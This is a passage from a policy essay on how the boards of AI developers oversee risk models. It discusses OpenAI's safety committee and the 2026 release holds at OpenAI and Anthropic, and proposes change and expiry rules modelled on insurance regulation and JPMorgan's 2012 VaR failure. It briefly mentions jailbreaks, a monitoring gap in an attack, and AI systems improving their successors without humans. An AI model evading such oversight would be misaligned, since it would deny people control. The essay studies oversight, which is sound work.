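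Employees can also bring problems directly to directors, either through the anonymous channel that California requires or by writing to them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote to the committee and two other bodies. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, said that OpenAI's handling of their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts. Wang had co-led the company's programme on safety cases, and the other two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They were presenting their own side of an employment dispute, and acknowledged that other versions were circulating. The committee could interview the remaining safety staff without their managers to find out whether they were still willing to report bad news, without having to decide who was right about the dismissals.

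### Freedom from commercial pressure

Before Christiano joined, the nonprofit had ten directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. Six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain. Altman runs the company and has invested in some of its partners and suppliers. Taylor's company builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, Adam D'Angelo's company is a major customer, and Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the financial companies Nubank and BNY, which are also OpenAI customers.

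Some of these ties are more serious than others. BNY is a large bank with many suppliers, and its chief executive would gain very little if OpenAI launched a model in March instead of May. A director whose product depends on the newest model has more to lose from a delay. Most of these directors would also satisfy an ordinary definition of independence, since Altman is the only one who works for the company. Customers also have some reason to want safe models, because a serious incident could harm their businesses. Still, OpenAI's customers are not an obvious choice for a committee meant to resist commercial pressure.

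Christiano's appointment helps, because he appears to fill the second nonprofit-only seat that OpenAI had promised by late October 2026. If no one else has left or joined, two of the eleven directors now serve only the nonprofit. The other nine must ignore stockholders' profits in safety decisions but consider them in almost all others. Annual training may help them remember this difference, but the German bank study suggests that people can record a convenient number even when they act on a less convenient one.

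A board that resists commercial pressure must also be able to withstand the reaction. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors fired Altman. Four days later, he returned after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left, as Stokel-Walker recounts. The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive but not enough support to make the dismissal last. An independent review found that the dismissal was prompted by a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety, so it is not a precedent for a board rejecting a risk model. But a director who remembers it may hesitate to refuse a launch that thousands of employees want, particularly if they own shares.

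### The delays that OpenAI's committee requested

Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that OpenAI's committee has done more than listen to management. He said under oath that it had twice "formally requested a delay" of AI models, and that its requests for information or more data before its final review had delayed releases on many other occasions. According to Not For Private Gain, he reported no resistance when the committee used its authority. The critics found this encouraging and rated OpenAI as compliant with the commitment that lets the committee require safeguards or halt a release.

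The testimony shows that the committee can slow a launch and that executives submit models to it for final review, but not what the directors reviewed. They might have requested a delay because a risk estimate depended on a doubtful assumption, because a safeguard had failed, or because a report was late. The requests for data are in some ways better evidence of independent judgment than the formal delays, because a director has to understand at least part of an argument to see what is missing from it. But a director could request the remaining test results just by following a checklist.

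It is also hard to tell why executives did not resist the delays. They may respect the committee's judgement, or the delays may have been too short to be worth opposing. Directors who questioned a central assumption a month before a profitable launch would probably meet more opposition. One such challenge would be better evidence of independent judgement than several uncontested delays.

OpenAI could settle much of this question without publishing anything useful to an attacker. Each time the committee intervenes, the company could disclose the date, the length of the delay, the kind of question the committee asked and whether staff changed an assumption or a safeguard as a result. OpenAI has promised annual public reports on its mission, the first due about a year after the October 2025 restructuring, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to include the committee's interventions. Even a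 short entry such as "the committee rejected the estimate of safeguard effectiveness, and staff lowered it after a new test" would show that the directors had examined the risk model.

### Who decided on the holds of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back AI models in the second half of 2026, but the public accounts mostly describe decisions by management. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its *Preparedness Framework* required. The delay is good evidence that the framework could constrain the company, but it could have happened without directors examining the threshold or the tests behind it.

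Later that month, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in training and new security measures, which it said would add an average of 20% to the computing power needed for parts of training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told reporters the measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the attack had shown how urgent they were. OpenAI also said it needed a broader approach than its current framework provided. By this account, the company was preparing for more capable models as well as fixing a failure. The critics give it some credit for recognising the problem but think it should have updated the framework before a serious incident. Neither account establishes that the committee ordered the pause.

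The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September looks more like a judgement about a particular release. OpenAI said it chose not to release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, so the warning seems to have come from staff. It is unclear from these accounts whether the committee demanded the hold, agreed to it or heard about it afterwards, so it would be a mistake to count the case as a board intervention just because the committee had the power to intervene.

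Anthropic's hold is more clearly tied in public to one person. On 30 November, eleven days after the company's stock-market debut, Dario Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. It had also moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* attributes the announcement to Amodei and does not mention a decision by the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The directors of a newly listed company would presumably have discussed a delay to its main product, but that would not mean they voted on it, and there is no public sign that they examined a risk model and found it inadequate.

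Amodei described the six-week training delay as a precaution rather than a response to a particular safety or security risk. It would give the company time to move technical staff to safety work and to better protect its models against theft. He acknowledged "costly delays", so Anthropic's management was willing to give up some revenue for safety soon after selling shares to the public. This counts against the view that executives will always choose to launch. It is weaker evidence about how they would handle a launch they believe to be safe, which is when a mistaken risk model does the most damage and an independent board would be most useful.

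Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models. The wait is meant to help prevent AI systems from improving their successors without human involvement, but a safety committee could also use it to question the staff's estimate of that risk. The committee will face a harder decision when Amodei wants to resume general releases: whether to accept his staff's judgement that the new safeguards are good enough or ask someone else to check.

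## When an endorsement should expire or be renewed

If Anthropic's committee accepts the new safeguards, it will be relying on tests of one AI model, with one set of tools, against the attacks known that month. These conditions can all change after the vote. The company may connect the model to laboratory software, testers may find a better way to draw out its abilities, attackers may get past a filter, and customers may use the model for something nobody anticipated.

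An assumption can also be out of date before anyone signs the endorsement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist said monitoring was missing in the Hugging Face attack because the company had underestimated what the AI model could do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for new tests when certain changes, such as letting customers retrain a released AI model, publishing it for download or adding significant features, mean that the old test report no longer reasonably applies. Staff have to notice the change and decide whether the old report still applies. Noticing is easy when the company publishes a model for download, but much harder when customers gradually give it longer and riskier tasks.

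Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* discusses gradual changes of this kind in companies that use AI, where a tool approved for summarising documents may end up ranking or screening them while the paperwork still gives the original purpose. She proposes a "functional continuity review", in which the board periodically confirms that a system still has the role and risks it had at approval. A developer's board could do the same for its risk model, since staff may start using a method approved for the monitored online service to judge AI agents inside the company. But directors can easily say yes when asked whether a model is still what they approved, and they would learn more from a list of the tools, customers and uses the company has added since the last vote.

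### The insurers' change policy

Under Article 115 of Solvency II, an insurer has to settle in advance which changes to its internal model need permission. The supervisor approves a change policy along with the model, and the policy divides changes into major and minor ones. The insurer may make minor changes on its own if it follows the policy, but it needs the supervisor's approval before making a major one. It also needs approval to change the policy itself, so it can't avoid a review by relabelling a major change as minor.

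Whether an endorsement needs renewing depends largely on which changes the policy treats as material. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* counts a change in a model's results as material if it could influence the decisions or judgement of the people who use them, including supervisors. An AI developer could use the same test. A 5% change would be material, for example, if it moved the risk estimate from just above the company's limit to just below it.

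Small changes can also add up to a major one, and an insurer's policy on model changes has to allow for this. Suppose the company in the misuse example treats a change as major if it moves the estimate by at least 25%. Staff revise one assumption a month for five months, and each revision lowers the estimate by 10%. None is major on its own, but together they lower the estimate by 41%. If the company's policy is to measure every change against the version the board last approved, the third revision goes to the directors, because the total reduction is then 27%.

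The delegated regulation also requires an insurer to change its model as soon as possible if validation shows that the model no longer meets the standards, and to adjust it when the business changes. At least once a quarter, the insurer must check whether the model still covers all the material risks in its scope.

### JPMorgan's new loss model

JPMorgan Chase's experience in 2012 shows the danger of changing a risk model in a hurry. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes the case. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, had built up a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that pay out depending on whether companies default. The office measured its risk using value at risk (VaR), the loss it expected to exceed on about one trading day in 20.

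In January 2012, the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its $125 million VaR limit. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary limit of $140 million until the end of the month. Meanwhile, the office was pressing for approval of a new VaR model that would produce lower figures. The bank's Model Review Group approved it on 30 January, and the office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million.

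The portfolio itself had not become safer. In the first three months of the year, the traders roughly tripled its size, from $51 billion to $157 billion by the net face value of the contracts. It later lost at least $6.2 billion.

The new model was also badly built. Staff copied data by hand between spreadsheets. According to the bank's own investigation, one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the volatility the model measured. The bank went back to the old model in May.

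A careful reviewer might have found the faulty formula, but a good re-approval rule could have stopped the change even if nobody did. Halving the reported risk is a major change by almost any definition, and the office wanted it while it was over its limit. The bank could have run both models side by side for a few months and used the higher figure until someone explained the difference. The portfolio's growth should have prompted another review by March, because the group had approved the model for a much smaller set of trades.

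In February, the bank also had an estimate from a different risk measure that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, which was very close to the actual loss. A risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". The bank had also told its federal supervisor about the new VaR model, but the supervisor did not ask why the reported risk had fallen so far. A rule that only required staff to notify someone would therefore not have been enough.

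The old model would not have predicted the $6.2 billion loss, since its daily VaR was only $132 million. But under that model, the office would have stayed over its limit and had to sell some of its positions or ask openly for permission to keep them.

The case supports an asymmetric rule for AI developers. Executives should be able to raise an estimate of danger immediately and on their own authority. Lowering it should require a validator's report and the board's approval, and the higher figure should apply until then. This rule will sometimes delay a real improvement in the risk model, but that seems acceptable when the people asking for the lower figure also want to launch the product.

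### Anthropic's triggers

Anthropic has changed its rules on when to reassess an AI model several times. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods) and also every three months. The October 2024 version kept the fourfold increase but replaced the three months with six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation. It measured both from the last fully assessed AI model, so small increases could add up to a trigger, much as small changes do for insurers.

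A company can measure computing power fairly objectively, but an AI model can become more dangerous without more training if someone gives it better tools. The elapsed-time trigger was meant to catch such improvements. Version 3.0, in February 2026, relied instead on Risk Reports every three to six months. With regular reports, a company can reconsider the whole risk model, including threat scenarios that no trigger would have reopened. But a company with a major release about every 110 days could launch one or two AI models between reports, so the documents it publishes with each launch have to cover those models' risks until the next report.

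Since the first version of the policy, Anthropic's board has had to approve changes to it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes this rule as still in force in May 2025, and it also applied to the February 2026 rewrite. Anthropic's directors have therefore approved the rules on when to reassess danger, but executives have approved most of the assessments.

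Board approval did not ensure that outsiders would notice when Anthropic dropped a promise. In 2023, the company promised to define ASL-4, a level in its scale of safety standards, by the time its AI models reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution, because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. According to Obsolete, the policy by then contained general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" that Anthropic had originally promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. Its main version history did not highlight the dropped commitment, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed it.

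A company has to be able to revise its policy, because it will learn things that make old promises look unwise. But a promise to define the next level before reaching it is meant to bind the company later, when its product is nearly finished and it is less willing to wait. A change policy could treat any weakening of a commitment as major, however small the edit, and require the company to list it at the top of the new version.

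### Astra and the missing update

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the document again before any reached it. The framework did not describe the safeguards that a Critical model would need, and staff had to halt further development until the company had specified them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

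The April 2025 rewrite had itself relaxed some rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" AI models with appropriate safeguards, when it had previously ruled out releasing any rated above "medium". The change is somewhat smaller than it looks, because the old method, which OpenAI called flawed, repeated the capability tests with the AI model's safeguards on, so the old and new ratings do not measure quite the same thing.

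OpenAI also promised to "review and potentially update" the framework at least once a year. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not updated the document since April 2025, and it still did not mention that the company had split into two entities or that the safety committee could halt a release. OpenAI may have kept its promise by reviewing the framework without changing it, but a yearly review is inadequate if it leaves the company's own structure out of date.

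In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August while staff were still testing Astra, the company promised to "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated from 2023. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later, when the company had still not published the framework update it had expected to make first.

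Whether OpenAI broke its own rule depends on what counts as specifying the safeguards. The company had written new security requirements and restarted the large run only once they were in place. A defender could say that OpenAI specified the safeguards outside the framework. Not For Private Gain argues that the company improvised them as needed instead of applying existing standards.

The safeguards may have been good. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used jailbreaks to ask for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if a company writes a standard and declares that it has met it within the same few weeks, outsiders can't tell whether it chose the standard to fit the product. OpenAI was therefore right to put the rules before the AI model originally. It had come closer to that order in June 2025, when it set out stronger safeguards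 for biology as its AI models were approaching the High threshold.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by late November 2026. On 28 September, it said it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. On 5 November, it released GPT-6 Cyber, another model rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Two weeks later, OpenAI described how it manages risk from training to deployment, but describing current practice does not commit the company to keeping it. By then, OpenAI had released at least two models at a level for which its published framework specified no safeguards.

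### A better test in the misuse example

In the misuse example, the board gave a six-month endorsement to a restricted version of the AI model, with its advanced biology functions switched off. Suppose the board also adopted a change policy. The figures are again invented.

| What changes | Who must approve | The released AI model meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate rises by less than 25% in total since the last approval and stays under the limit | The owner, who tells the safety committee at its next quarterly meeting | Stays as it is |
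| The estimate rises by 25% or more but stays under the limit | The safety committee, at its next quarterly meeting | Stays as it is |
| The estimate rises above the limit | The safety committee, within four weeks | Executives restrict it within a day |
| Any revision lowers the estimate | The safety committee, after a validator's report | The higher estimate stays in force |
| The company wants to add tools, admit a new group of customers or publish the AI model for download | The safety committee, before the change | Continues on the old terms |

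Two months after the launch, a tester finds a better way to prompt the AI model and lets it check its own work. The model's success rate on a laboratory-planning task rises from 10% to 30%. The old score supported the estimate that this version doubles an attacker's chance of success, a 100% increase. If that increase grows in proportion to the score, it is now 300%. Safeguards that stop 80% of the help leave a 60% increase, and the estimated number of extra catastrophes a year rises from 0.004 to 0.012, above the limit of 0.01.

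The increase may not grow in proportion to the score. If it only doubles when the score triples, the estimate is 0.008 and the company is still within its limit. No test can show which figure is right, but the owner should not choose between them on her own, because her choice would decide whether the company may continue as before. Under the change policy, she uses 0.012 and tells the committee's chair the same day.

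The executives then have to decide what to restrict. The AI model has had this ability since launch, but the company has only just learned of it. If the tester took her method from a public forum, attackers can already use it, and staff should block it or switch off the remaining laboratory functions that afternoon. If she invented it and has told nobody outside the company, a narrower restriction may be enough while the validator repeats the test.

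The company probably doesn't have to withdraw the AI model completely. Suppose nothing else changes and it takes another month to bring the estimate back to 0.004. The first year would then include three months at a rate of 0.012 and nine at 0.004, for a total of 0.006, which is below the limit. This supports an orderly review, though the calculation still assumes only 20 attempts a year. The three months at the higher rate also leave less room under the limit for a universal jailbreak later in the year.

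OpenAI's framework is vague about this situation. If there is reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working as expected, the company will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient. The framework sets no deadline and has no rule for the released AI model in the meantime. OpenAI has a much clearer rule for suspicious activity during training. When monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Customers depend on a released AI model, so 30 minutes would be too short for a disputed test result. But the company could use the same principle with a longer deadline, so that the restrictions stay if the committee has not approved a new estimate after four weeks.

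A week into the review, the safeguards team reports that its filters now stop 84% of the help, up from 80%. That would leave an increase of 48% and lower the estimate to 0.0096, just under the limit. The directors should be as suspicious of this figure as JPMorgan should have been of its new VaR model. If the red team made 200 attempts and the safeguards stopped 80% of them, the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 85%, so the improvement could be due to chance. It may also be real, and a validator can find out by running more attempts.

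### Releases only weeks apart

Frequent re-approval could use up directors' limited time. The four members of the part-time committee described earlier had 48 working days a year between them, or 12 each. If the company updates its AI models 24 times a year and every update needs full re-approval, each director can spend only half a day on each update, and they would probably approve nearly everything. If the change policy requires re-approval only for major changes, and there are four of those a year, each director can spend three days on each one.

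Outside reviewers also have little time between releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber nine weeks after Astra, and even a rapid assurance review of the kind that Gomez and colleagues describe takes six to eight weeks. To finish before the next release, a reviewer would have to start almost immediately, perhaps before the new AI model was ready to test. It makes more sense to validate the lasting parts of the risk model on a separate schedule and test only the uplift and the safeguards before each release.

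*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* allows an insurer to recalculate only part of its capital requirement and reuse earlier results for the rest, if it can show that a full calculation would not give a materially different answer. The insurer may not do this for the regular official calculation. A developer's board could likewise accept a short update for most releases and require a complete re-approval once or twice a year. OpenAI already expects most deployments to reuse safeguards from earlier ones.

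If a company reuses old results often enough, some assumptions may never come up for review. A new AI model doesn't prompt anyone to reconsider the assumption of 20 attempts a year, since that figure doesn't come from testing the AI model. An expiry date is useful mainly for assumptions like this one. Six months seems reasonable for a company with a major release every 110 days, because at most two releases would rely on the same endorsement, whereas three or four could with a yearly expiry.

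An expiry date can also cause the haste it is supposed to prevent. JPMorgan's reviewers approved the new VaR model one day before the temporary limit ran out. If an expired endorsement meant closing a profitable service overnight, directors would be under great pressure to renew it, whatever the validator had found. A milder consequence would be easier to enforce. The existing service could continue on its old terms for, say, another three months, but the company could not rely on the expired risk model to add customers, restore functions or release a new AI model. Executives planning their next launch would then have good reason to start the renewal early.
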